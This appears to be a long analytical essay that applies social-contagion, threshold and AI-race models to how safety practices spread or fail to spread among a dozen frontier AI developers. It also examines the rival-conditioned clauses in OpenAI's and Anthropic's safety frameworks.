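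Inequality in the number of contacts works against a sudden jump in adoption. In a localized network, a product with low attractiveness can survive by circulating among the members with the most contacts, but they are such a tiny share of the population that their adoption barely raises the total that everyone responds to. Xue, Cui and Di show this by comparing networks that differ in who is connected to whom but not in how many contacts each member has. When well-connected members mostly have ties to one another, adoption stays near them and rarely reaches people with few contacts. When ordinary members connect them, adoption passes through those members from one well-connected member to the next, and the total grows enough for feedback to drive further adoption.

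In the simulations with α = 1, final adoption jumps on square grids, random networks, small-world networks (grids with some random long-distance ties), and one standard type of network with hubs. On the grids, it goes straight to almost 100%. The transition becomes continuous only in some sparse networks with very unequal numbers of contacts. The jump returns in the most unequal networks tested, which are close to a star with everyone tied to a few enormous hubs, because the hubs can reach nearly everyone directly.

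### The trade-off between starting and jumping

Localization makes it easier for a product to get started but harder for it to jump. For random networks with an average of ⟨*k*⟩ contacts, Xue and colleagues derive

β_c = 1/(⟨*k*⟩³*L*² + ⟨*k*⟩ − 1),

where β_c is the critical value of β. If the average number of contacts stays the same, a higher *L* lowers β_c and, by the fitted formula, raises α_c. Extra ties can lower both.

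One pair of networks, related by rewiring, illustrates the trade-off. In the more localized network, β_c is 0.104 and α_c is 1.17, while in the other they are 0.183 and 0.58. Suppose α is 0.8. A product with β = 0.15 will catch on in the first network but die out in the second. As β increases from zero, adoption in the first network grows gradually once β passes 0.104, while adoption in the second stays at zero until β reaches 0.183 and then jumps.

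Rewiring can have a much larger effect than this. The 2023 version includes a series of artificial networks, each with 100,000 members and 138,849 ties, in which each member's number of contacts stays the same from one network to the next. β_c is 0.32 and α_c is 1.3 when popular members are tied to unpopular ones as far as possible, compared with 0.08 and 6.5 when popular members are tied to each other. The formula for β_c can't explain this difference, because its derivation assumes random ties and makes *L* depend only on how many contacts people have, which rewiring doesn't change. The evidence that rewiring moves both thresholds therefore comes from the simulations.

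Contagions also tend to be slower and smaller in networks with a higher α_c. Each real network was simulated with β set 0.1 above its own critical point and α set at its own tricritical point. Networks with a high α_c took longer to reach 10% adoption and ended up with fewer adopters, even though this set-up gave them stronger feedback.

### A test of the fit on an even network

If everyone has the same number of contacts in the same arrangement, all centrality scores are equal and *L* is 0. The fitted formula then gives α_c = 0, so even the weakest global feedback would produce a jump. The calculation for a well-mixed population instead gives α_c = 1/*k*, so with ten contacts each, feedback of α = 0.05 should leave the transition continuous.

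Three of the networks in the 2023 version are close enough to even to check this. Each has 1,000 members.

| Network | Average contacts | α_c from the fit | 1/*k* | Simulated α_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 9.87 | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Facebook | 100.31 | 0.0023 | 0.0100 | 0.0260 |
| Twitter | 500.63 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | 0.0046 |

The fit is too low by a factor of about 3 for the first network, 11 for the second and 23 for the third. The value 1/*k* is also too low, but only by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6, so it falls with the number of contacts at about the right rate. Part of the remaining gap may come from the method of detecting a jump, which relies on finding a separate cluster of very large contagions. Just above the tricritical point, a jump is small and easy to miss among 1,000 people.

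(These three are odd examples of real networks. They contain almost exactly 1%, 10% and 50% of all possible ties, which suggests that someone generated them at random. That doesn't spoil them as a test of the formula.)

The fit's failure here is unsurprising, since the 49 networks behind it all had hubs and none had an *L* as low as these three. But AI developers who all watch one another form an almost perfectly even network, so anyone who applied the published formula to them would wrongly conclude that any global feedback, however weak, leads to a jump.

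### From "discontinuous" to "mixed-order"

The 2023 version called the jump a discontinuous transition and the boundary a tricritical point. The 2025 revision calls the jump a mixed-order transition and the boundary a reinforcement threshold, but the model and the fitted formula are the same.

Physicists often use "discontinuous" for first-order transitions such as the boiling of water. These typically begin by nucleation, in which a patch of the new state, such as a bubble, happens to grow large enough to keep expanding. In a continuous transition, fluctuations of every size appear near the critical point. A mixed-order transition combines the jump of a first-order transition with the fluctuations of a continuous one. *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) reports a mixed-order transition in a disordered superconducting network, where the flow of heat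 makes the electrical resistance change abruptly, with long-lived intermediate states near the critical point.

Xue and colleagues found the same mixture in their simulated contagions. They ran five million simulations at the critical point for each of several values of α, using a network of artists' pages on Facebook. Most contagions died out early, and their sizes followed a power law, with many small contagions, fewer medium-sized ones and no typical size. When α reached about 0.15, a cluster of giant contagions appeared, with a gap in size between them and the rest.

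Calling the transition mixed-order matters because it changes what someone could observe in advance. As a product's attractiveness approaches the critical point, the contagions that fail get larger and last longer. If many similar practices were spreading among AI developers, a run of them that got unusually far before dying out could be a sign that the next one might be adopted by most of the field. With only a handful of practices, that pattern would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

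The duration of a contagion can also help distinguish the two kinds of jump. In *Distinct routes to phase transitions in spatial activation systems* (2026), jumps that begin by nucleation take twice as long in a system twice as wide. Mixed-order jumps, in which each change triggers others throughout the system, take only about 1.6 times as long. Like Michard and Bouchaud's test, this one requires comparing several systems.

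The term "tricritical point" still describes the boundary reasonably well. In the well-mixed calculation, when *k*α is exactly 1, final adoption grows with the square root of the distance from the critical point instead of in proportion to it. Min and San Miguel find the same square-root growth at the tricritical point of their model.

### Adopters who change their minds

Nobody drops the product in the original model, so it can't show whether adoption survives when conditions get worse. Zhang and Cui (2026), in *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion*, let adopters drop the product and take it up again. In each round an adopter drops it with probability μ, and until then keeps trying to persuade others. The feedback now depends on how many people currently have the product.

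With strong enough feedback, this version has a true first-order jump with hysteresis. Zhang and Cui's formula for the tricritical point is

α_c = β_c*K*,

where *K* is a measure of localization. If nearly all of the influence belongs to *m* members out of *N*, *K* is about *N*/*m*. On an even network it is 1, so both α_c and β_c equal μ/*k*. With μ = 1 that is 1/*k*, in agreement with the calculation for the original model, and the problem of a zero threshold doesn't arise.

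Once α is above α_c, adoption that has already taken hold survives until β drops to

β_c − (√α − √α_c)²/*K*.

In an even network where each person has ten contacts and μ = 0.6, β_c and α_c are both 0.06. If α is 0.12, Zhang and Cui's simplified equation predicts that a small group of initial adopters won't lead to lasting adoption until β reaches 0.06, where adoption jumps to about 50%. If β then decreases, adoption declines to about 29% and collapses when β falls below 0.05. If α is 0.24, established adoption can survive even at β = 0, when people adopt the product only because others have it.

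This is probably the better version for safety practices, since a developer can drop a safeguard as easily as it can adopt one.

### Other ways of combining influences

In *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions*, Sharma and Singh (2026) make the chance of adoption depend on three things: how well an idea suits the person (affinity), how many of the person's contacts have adopted it, and the overall share of adopters. In their simulations on networks of 1,000 people, most contagions stay small, but a minority reach much of the network. Giving more weight to either the overall share or the person's contacts makes large contagions rarer and slower.

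Sharma and Singh suggest that strong global influence sets off adoption too early in poorly connected parts of the network, but there may be a simpler reason. The three weights must add up to one, so putting more weight on the overall share leaves less for affinity and contacts, and at the start the overall share is almost zero. If the weight on the overall share rises from one-third to two-thirds and the other two split the rest equally, the first potential adopters become half as likely to adopt. Xue and colleagues add feedback on top of a product's existing appeal, so the feedback never holds back early adoption. An AI developer that normally judges a safeguard on its merits, and also takes notice when rivals adopt it, resembles Xue and colleagues' adopters. One that cares less about the merits because it is waiting to see what the industry does resembles Sharma and Singh's, and a field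 full of such developers might never start adopting the safeguard.

Sharma and Singh also use "phase transition" for the moment when a single contagion speeds up, which is sudden only in the sense of being fast. Their real data come from two product review sites, Ciao and Epinions, where they reconstruct contagions from users who rated a product after someone they trusted had done so. Nearly all of these contagions are tiny and a very few are large, but the large ones don't form a separate cluster as they do in the simulations. Sharma and Singh attribute this partly to noise and overlapping contagions, and they may be right, but the data don't support a jump.

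Jumps can also come from reinforcement within groups, such as a school class or a team at work. *Group dynamics shape contagion onsets and multistable active phases under collective reinforcement* (Lamata-Otín, Malizia and colleagues, 2026) models people who move between groups, where several adopters together are more persuasive than the sum of their separate efforts. If people in groups of three switch groups very quickly, a jump requires two adopters to be more than four times as persuasive as one. When people switch more slowly, as they do in records of face-to-face contact from schools and other real settings, a jump requires far stronger reinforcement. Models that ignore how long people stay in a group therefore underestimate the reinforcement needed for a jump.

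With group sizes taken from a high school, adoption jumps as before when two adopters are about nine times as persuasive as one. When they are about 700 times as persuasive, which is hardly realistic, the model has three stable states: no adoption, limited adoption sustained by the largest groups, and wide adoption. A much milder version of the middle state seems possible among AI developers. Members of an industry body might keep each other following a practice for years without it ever spreading to developers outside.

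## What happens to the jump with a dozen unequal developers

Xue and colleagues simulated networks with thousands of members, but there are only a dozen to twenty frontier developers. Strictly speaking, a group that small can't have a phase transition. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) explains that the behaviour of a finite system comes from a finite sum of smooth terms, which is itself smooth, and that only an infinite sum can have a sharp break. In a small magnet, for example, the average magnetisation passes steeply but continuously through zero as the outside field reverses.

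The smooth change is an average over many histories that start under the same conditions. AI development has had only one history, and adoption within a single history moves in steps. Developers adopt one at a time, so in a field of twelve every step is at least 8.3 percentage points.

### The spread of possible outcomes

Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, works out how the possible histories are distributed. One member of a group of *N* adopts whatever the others do, and each of the rest is equally likely to have any threshold from 1 to *N*. The probability that adoption stops at exactly *k* members is

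C(*N*−1, *k*−1) × *k*^(*k*−2)/*N*^(*k*−1) × (1 − *k*/*N*)^(*N*−*k*).

The first factor is the number of ways to choose the *k* − 1 followers. The second is the chance that they bring one another in without a break, and the third is the chance that everyone else holds out. With *N* = 12, the formula gives:

| Final adopters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
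| Probability | 38% | 15% | 9% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 8% |

The distribution has two peaks, one where nobody follows and a smaller one where everybody does. The average is about four adopters, but only 6% of histories end with exactly four.

Small groups are also much more likely to reach full adoption by luck. In this example, the chance that everyone adopts is 1/*N*, which is 8.3% for twelve developers and 0.1% for a thousand.

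Fontanari also varies the distribution of thresholds, so that the share of members with a threshold of *x* or lower is *x*^*c*. In an infinite population, one starter brings in everyone if *c* is below 1 and almost nobody if *c* is above 1. In a population of *N* members, the average outcome changes over a range of *c* whose width is proportional to 1/√*N*. If that rule holds for very small groups, the range is about nine times as wide for twelve developers as for a thousand. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026) corrects part of the earlier paper's mathematics for large cascades but keeps this result.

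Two peaks can appear even when the transition is continuous, so they are not evidence of a discontinuous one. *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?* (Rapallo, Scalas and Terna, 2025) studies a classic epidemic model that amounts to Xue and colleagues' model without global feedback and with everyone connected to everyone else. In a large population, the final outbreak size grows continuously from zero as the disease becomes more infectious. In small populations, however, repeated runs split into small and large outbreaks once the first case infects somewhat more than one other person on average. With one initial case, 16 other people and an average of 1.2, the outbreak stays small 63% of the time. Starting with two cases lowers that to 27%.

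Xue and colleagues test for a jump by looking for a separate peak of giant contagions at the critical point. With a dozen developers, the critical point is so blurred that this test would be very hard to apply, even if someone could rerun history.

If a practice has a 37% chance of taking off each time someone introduces it, as in the 16-person example with one initial case, it will need 2.7 independent introductions on average to take off. A safeguard that one developer tried and nobody copied may therefore have been just as attractive as one that spread.

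### One firm's threshold can decide everything

In a version of Granovetter's riot example with twelve developers, one at each threshold from 0 to 11, all twelve end up restricting their models. Raising the threshold of 1 to 2 leaves only one adopter, as in the crowd of 100, while raising the threshold of 6 to 7 stops adoption at six. Each developer can stop the process at a different point by being slightly more reluctant, so the final number can be anything from 0 to 12.

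When there are only a dozen developers, one developer's decision can greatly affect whether adoption spreads, and that decision may depend on a new board member or the chief executive's mood. In a field of thousands, several developers would probably share each threshold, so if one held back, another would take its place, but a dozen developers have few such substitutes. A sudden spread among them may therefore result from events at a single company and have little to do with the strength of global feedback. This makes it different from a phase transition, in which a slight change in conditions that affect everyone has a huge effect and no individual matters much.

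### The size of the first adopter

One developer in twelve is 8.3% of the field, whereas the earlier calculation of the tricritical point assumed that the first adopter was a negligible share of the population. Suppose instead that a share *a* adopts at the start. The people who never adopt are then the part of the remaining 1 − *a* who receive no persuasive pitch, so the equation for final adoption *r* becomes

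−ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *a*)) = *k*β*r* + *k*α*r*²/2.

As before, *k* is the number of others each adopter approaches, β is the attractiveness of the practice and α is the strength of global feedback. Xue and colleagues' paper contains neither this equation nor the limits that follow from it.

Solve the equation for *k*β and see how it changes as *r* increases. If *k*β always rises with *r*, each level of attractiveness leads to one level of adoption and nothing jumps. If *k*β falls anywhere, adoption has to leap over that stretch. Setting the slope to zero shows that such a stretch exists only if

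ln(1 − *a*) > (*s* − 1)(3 − *s*)/2 − ln *s*, where *s* = √(*k*α).

The largest initial share that still allows a jump is therefore 1.8% at *k*α = 2, 8.2% at *k*α = 3 and 17.6% at *k*α = 4. Above *k*α = 4 the limit falls, because large initial groups then set off wide adoption even when the practice has no appeal of its own, so there is no low level of adoption to jump from. Two developers in twelve (16.7%) are just below the highest limit, and three (25%) exceed the limit at any strength of feedback.

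The table shows final adoption at *k*α = 2. With a negligible first adopter, adoption would stay at zero up to *k*β = 1 and then jump to about 68%.

| *k*β | 1% adopt at the start | 8.3% adopt at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% | 21% |
| 0.60 | 3% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 4% | 48% |
| 0.80 | 6% | 62% |
| 0.85 | 10% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 58% | 70% |
| 1.00 | 70% | 76% |

If 1% have adopted at the start, adoption still jumps from about 17% to 50% at *k*β = 0.867. If 8.3% have, or one developer in twelve, adoption rises steeply but doesn't jump. With *k*α = 4, it jumps even in that case, from about 26% to 80% at *k*β = 0.30. When each developer approaches eleven others, *k*α = 4 means that universal adoption would add 36 percentage points to the chance that one developer persuades another. Feedback that strong is conceivable, but nobody has measured it.

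The equation describes averages over a large population, so it is only approximate for twelve developers. At this size, the difference between 8.2% and 8.3% means nothing, and chance matters more. At *k*β = 1, a single developer that approaches eleven others persuades none of them 35% of the time, however strong the feedback is.

Hasegawa and Nemoto (2016), in *Sudden spreading of infections in an epidemic model*, found the same pattern in a model without global feedback, where each person needs two successful pushes to adopt. They simulated up to 512,000 people with nine contacts each. When 0.1% started as adopters, the largest connected group of adopters jumped from about 1% of the network to about 70%. The jump faded as the initial share rose towards 10%. With 0.1% at the start, it disappeared if people had five contacts or fewer. Hasegawa and Nemoto conclude that a marketing campaign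 with few initial adopters is all or nothing, while one with many gets a more proportionate return on extra effort.

If developers pay attention to a rival in proportion to its size, Google has much more than one-twelfth of the influence as a first adopter, and Magic has much less. A practice that starts at Magic might then fail to spread until it became slightly more attractive, and after that spread to the whole field. The same practice starting at Google would be more likely to spread roughly in line with its merits.

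### Steady pressure from outside

Governments, customers and journalists also press developers to adopt safety practices. If a temporary campaign would convince a share *a* of developers on its own, it changes the equation for final adoption in exactly the same way as an initial share *a*. Lasting pressure needs the version of the model in which adopters can change their minds. Suppose that developers drop a practice at rate 1 and that outside pressure makes non-adopters adopt at rate ε. Adoption *x* is stable when as many developers take up the practice as drop it:

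(ε + *k*β*x* + *k*α*x*²)(1 − *x*) = *x*.

The same search for a stretch where *k*β falls as *x* rises shows that a jump now requires

*k*α > (1 + ε^(1/3))³.

Without outside pressure, the right-hand side is 1, which is the tricritical point. Because of the cube root, even slight pressure makes a large difference. Pressure that could sustain 0.1% adoption on its own raises the requirement to 1.33. At 1% the requirement is 1.8, and at about 9% it is 3.1.

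The tricritical point disappears when ε is above zero, because a continuous transition has to rise from zero adoption, and with outside pressure somebody always adopts eventually. Jumps can still happen if feedback is strong, but they get smaller as feedback weakens and vanish at an ordinary critical point. Water also has a critical point, and at pressures above it, water changes from a liquid to a gas without boiling.

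A safety practice that governments have been requesting for years is therefore unlikely to show a sudden jump in adoption. Pressure from governments still raises adoption, however attractive or unattractive developers find the practice, so the lack of a jump needn't worry people who want developers to adopt it.

### Who is tied to whom

In all of these calculations, every developer influences every other equally. Real ties between developers are uneven, and no public dataset seems to cover them all.

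Career profiles and company announcements show which researchers have moved between developers, but not what they brought with them. Researchers who move take know-how from the old employer to the new one, so a developer that keeps losing staff to rivals spreads its methods without learning theirs. Attitudes may not transfer in the same way, because someone who quits over an employer's safety policy will probably argue against that policy in the next job.

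Papers and open weights (trained model parameters that anyone can download) are easier to trace, through citations and download counts. They reach everyone at once, including developers that publish nothing in return, so they work more like outside pressure than like a tie between two firms. They also seem to spread capabilities more effectively than restraint. A rival can learn from a paper how to run a safety test, but the release of a powerful open model gives a developer little reason to keep its own model closed.

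Cloud and chip contracts connect developers through their suppliers, and companies announce some of these contracts or disclose them to investors. If a cloud provider required all its customers to run a safety test, several developers would adopt it in the same month. This would look like contagion between developers, but the provider's requirement would be the common cause.

Industry bodies publish their membership, though much of what members tell one another stays private. Members of such a body can all influence one another, and each hears from several others, as complex contagion requires. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are among the twelve developers on METR's list of published safety frameworks.

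None of those twelve is Chinese, so a study of that list alone would miss China's developers. Developers in one country share laws, customers and a pool of staff, while papers and open weights probably account for much of the influence between countries. Lamata-Otín and colleagues find that weakly connected groups need stronger reinforcement before adoption jumps. Their data come from face-to-face contact, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a practice could spread rapidly among US developers without spreading abroad.

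*A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) shows that a wide range of thresholds for overall adoption can emerge when individuals respond only to their neighbours. If two developers are equally cautious, the one with more ties to early adopters will adopt first, and an observer may think it is less cautious.

A jump would be less likely if spreading were concentrated on a few central members, which is called localization. This network may be too even for Xue and colleagues' fitted formula to be reliable, but Zhang and Cui's formula for adopters who change their minds gives a rough idea of the effect. The table assumes that developers persuade only the other members of an inner group, while everyone responds to the total number of adopters among all twelve. Both critical values are multiples of the rate at which developers drop the practice.

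| Inner group | Attractiveness needed for lasting adoption, β_c | Feedback needed for a jump, α_c |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve developers | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Six, as in the Frontier Model Forum | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Three | 0.50 | 2.00 |

With an inner group of three, a jump needs 22 times as much feedback as with all twelve. Each of the three has fewer colleagues to persuade, and even if all of them adopt, the total rises only to 25%. (A smaller group needs a more attractive practice as well, because it has fewer ties. In Xue and colleagues' trade-off, where localization makes it easier to start, the number of ties stays the same.)

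Differences in size could undo part of this. If the three are the largest developers and observers treat them as 80% of the industry, their adoption raises the perceived total from 0% to 80%, and the feedback needed for a jump falls from 2.00 to about 0.63. The threshold therefore depends on whether developers count all rivals equally or weight them by size, and there is little evidence on which they do.

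### Copying the firms that are ahead

Companies may also care more about how well adopters are doing than about how many there are. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulates 1,000 firms that can switch to a digital technology. Conventional firms grow by 15% a period on average and digital ones by 150%, with large random variation. Under the main rule, a firm looks only at neighbours worth more than itself and switches once a large enough share of them, typically about 70%, are digital.

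When 1% of firms were digital at the start, this rule produced a cascade in 99% of runs. Almirall and colleagues count a run as a cascade only if adoption takes off quickly and reaches half of all firms. When firms copied the crowd instead, adoption typically stayed at about 1%. When each firm switched at a constant random rate regardless of what the others did, adoption rose slowly to about 50% without taking off, as expected under steady outside pressure with no feedback.

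The failure of crowd-copying is weaker evidence than it seems. Firms in that experiment had four neighbours on average, so a typical firm needed three of them to be digital when hardly any firms were. The position of the first adopters had a clearer effect. In networks on the edge of a cascade, cascades occurred in 47% of runs when the first adopters were placed at random, 86% when they were well-connected firms, and 16% when they were in a single cluster.

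Cascades happened reliably when firms watched 10 to 50 others, and never when they watched 100 or more. Almirall and colleagues link this to the number of peers that people can keep track of, but the simulation doesn't limit attention. A likelier reason is that the first firms to switch are those with almost no conventional firm ahead of them among those they watch, and such firms become rarer as each firm watches more others.

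Almirall and colleagues did not test a group as small as the AI industry, but their rule can be worked out by hand for twelve developers who all watch one another. Suppose that each developer adopts once 70% of those ranked ahead of it have adopted, and that the ranking stays fixed. If the leader adopts first, the second-placed developer follows because the only developer ahead of it has adopted. The number of adopters rises from 1 to 2, 3, 5, 8 and then 12, reaching the whole field in five rounds. If the second-placed developer adopts first, the leader has nobody to copy and everyone else sees at most half of the developers ahead of them adopting, so the number of adopters stays at one.

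The rule seems to fit capabilities better than safeguards. Cascades occurred in 8% of runs when digital firms grew only twice as fast as conventional ones on average, and in none when they grew 1.5 times as fast. A training method that puts a developer visibly ahead could spread this way. A safeguard that delays a developer's products would make that developer a worse example to copy, no matter how many others had adopted the safeguard.

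## Models of rivalry and the conditions developers have written about each other

Threshold models generally assume that adoption by others does not make a practice less attractive. This may be wrong for firms that compete for customers. Economists call a practice a strategic complement if an actor gains more from adopting it when others do, and a strategic substitute if the actor gains less. A shared format for reporting security flaws is a complement, because it becomes more useful as more developers use it. Keeping a powerful model off general sale could be either, because the last developer still selling one gets everyone else's customers but also all the blame if something goes wrong. The first effect makes restraint a substitute, and the second makes it a complement.

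### Six identical developers

Suppose that six identical developers are each deciding whether to adopt a safeguard. Adoption costs 3 and brings a benefit of

*v* + *sn*,

where *v* is the benefit of adopting alone, *n* is the number of other adopters, and *s* is the effect of each of them. A developer adopts if the benefit at least covers the cost.

If *v* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the safeguard is a complement. A lone adopter gets a benefit of 1 at a cost of 3, so the outcome in which nobody adopts is stable. If all six adopt, each gets a benefit of 3.5, which exceeds the cost, so that outcome is also stable. A subsidy that persuaded four developers to adopt would lead the other two to adopt, and could then end.

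If *v* = 4 and *s* = −0.5, the safeguard is a substitute. A lone adopter gets 4, two adopters get 3.5 each and three get 3 each, but a fourth would get only 2.5. Exactly three developers therefore adopt, and there is no cascade. The model does not determine which three. If a government forces one of the others to adopt, one of the three volunteers will drop out and the total will return to three.

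The table shows how many developers adopt as the cost changes.

| Cost | Complement, cost falling | Complement, cost rising | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a complement, adoption jumps from none to all six developers, and the jump back to none happens at a different cost, whereas with a substitute, adoption rises one developer at a time. A substitute has a negative *J* in the equation *x* = *F*(*h* + *Jx*), so the right-hand side falls as *x* rises. The two sides can then be equal at only one value of *x*, so adoption has no second level to jump to.

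The last column also shows identical developers adopting at different times. If the cost falls by 0.5 a year, they adopt one after another over five years. The economist Jennifer Reinganum found a similar pattern in 1981 for two identical firms choosing when to install a cost-saving technology that becomes cheaper over time. One firm adopts early and the other late because the technology is worth more to the first adopter than to the second.

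This is another way the order of adoption can mislead. In this example, each adoption delayed the next, but Granovetter's method would give the six developers thresholds of 0 to 5, as if each had been waiting for the ones before it.

### Safety in a race

In race models, developers adopt or drop safety precautions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues model pairs of developers that compete for a large prize and earn a little in each round. These precautions cost money and slow a developer down. A developer that skips them is *u* times as fast, but loses everything with probability *p*. Developers that finish together share the prize. A population of 100 virtual developers plays this game, and those that do badly tend to copy those that do well.

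When the prize is close, the result depends on the risk:

- If *p* is below 1 − 1/*u*, unsafe development spreads, and developers are better off as a group for it.
- If *p* is between 1 − 1/*u* and 1 − 1/(3*u*), unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were safe.
- If *p* is higher still, safe development spreads.

With *u* = 1.5, the boundaries are at 33% and 78%. When the prize is so distant that earnings in each round matter more, safe development does better. The conflict can then reverse, with developers taking fewer risks than would be best for the group.

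The payoffs also show when safety is a complement. If we ignore the small earnings along the way and count the whole prize as 1, the value of winning alone by unsafe means is *q* = (1 − *p*)*u*, which allows for the risk and the time saved.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | *q* | *q*/2 |

Choosing safety lowers a developer's payoff by *q* − 1/2 if its rival is safe and by *q*/2 if its rival is unsafe. The first reduction is smaller whenever *q* is below 1, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/*u*. So in this model, safety is a complement exactly when everyone would be better off if all were safe.

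Universal safety is stable only if safe development is also the better choice when the rival is safe, which requires *q* to be below 1/2. With *u* = 1.5, the risk has to be above 67%. Safe development then spreads once its share of the population passes *q*/(1 − *q*), which is 82% if the risk is 70% and 18% if the risk is 90%.

These are enormous risks, and a smaller speed advantage doesn't lower them much. Even if skipping precautions makes a developer only 5% faster, universal safety is unstable unless the risk is above about 52%, because the narrowest win brings the whole prize instead of half. With twelve developers in one race, the threshold would be about 92%, because a lone developer that skipped precautions would get the whole prize instead of a twelfth. A small difference in speed may matter far less in the real industry, where several developers can make money at once. *Social physics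 in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise notes that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all race, but advanced AI may support several coexisting solutions.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled the same race on networks of up to about 1,000 developers. On grids, the results were nearly the same as when every developer competes with every other. But when a few developers had far more ties than the rest, unsafe development became much less common. In long races, committing the best-connected developer to safety was usually enough to make all the others safe.

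Hubs have this influence because they take part in more races and so earn more in total, and others copy high earners. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of ties, the advantage of unequal networks almost disappeared. Frontier developers are few and most compete with one another, so the results for a fully connected population, which has no hubs to provide that advantage, are probably the better guide.

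### When a disaster hurts everyone

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is above it. If that risk is low enough, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but developing only as fast as the safety threshold rises is. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so the same two firms could end up in either one. Of the race models, this one comes closest to having the two stable states of a threshold model.

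Even in the slower equilibrium, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader waits. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

A model with two firms poorly represents an industry with a dozen. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. However, competition can favour safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider, which is closer to a frontier developer,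 may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its investment.

People in an experiment also treated safety as a complement, choosing it more often when their opponent had. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe choices also brought a higher immediate payoff, but raised the participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. Their opponent's behaviour mattered more, and in the fullest analyses, covering 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent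 made an unsafe move as after a safe one.

This suggests that carelessness can spread between rivals even when the consequences are serious. The evidence is tentative because Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to study the effect of the level of risk, and turned to opponents' behaviour after finding none. The evidence that people took more risks when they fell behind is weaker, since its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis included their first move. A company's board may also respond to risk more carefully than someone playing a short game.

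### OpenAI's condition

OpenAI and Anthropic have written some of their own thresholds down. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, the company may lower the safeguards it requires if one other frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives four conditions. OpenAI has to:

1. rigorously confirm that the risks have changed
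2. publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements
3. assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Under the framework, OpenAI will also share information to support the last point, and the adjustment applies only to the capability in question, such as help with biological weapons.

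This clause sets a threshold of one for relaxing a safeguard. Unlike a rioter in Granovetter's model, OpenAI is permitted but not required to act once its threshold is reached. The fourth condition also prevents it from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level. The third condition probably becomes easier to meet as more developers relax, because one more weakly protected model adds less to a risk that is already high, and in that respect relaxing is a complement.

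Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. When the company's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk that other developers' models already pose.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the framework partly because of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

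### Anthropic's several thresholds

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has included a provision about careless rivals since its first version in 2023. That provision covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), the second version was broader. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

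Version 3.0, of February 2026, reversed the starting point. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards and would lower them only if competitors had weaker ones. It now begins with more modest safeguards and will add stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. This change would make no long-run difference in a model with one stable state, but in a model with two, such as the first example with six developers, the starting point can determine whether everyone adopts or nobody does.

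An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out three situations. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.

| Situation | What has to be true of competitors | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | None will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
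| Competitors are careful | All that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | One uses a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

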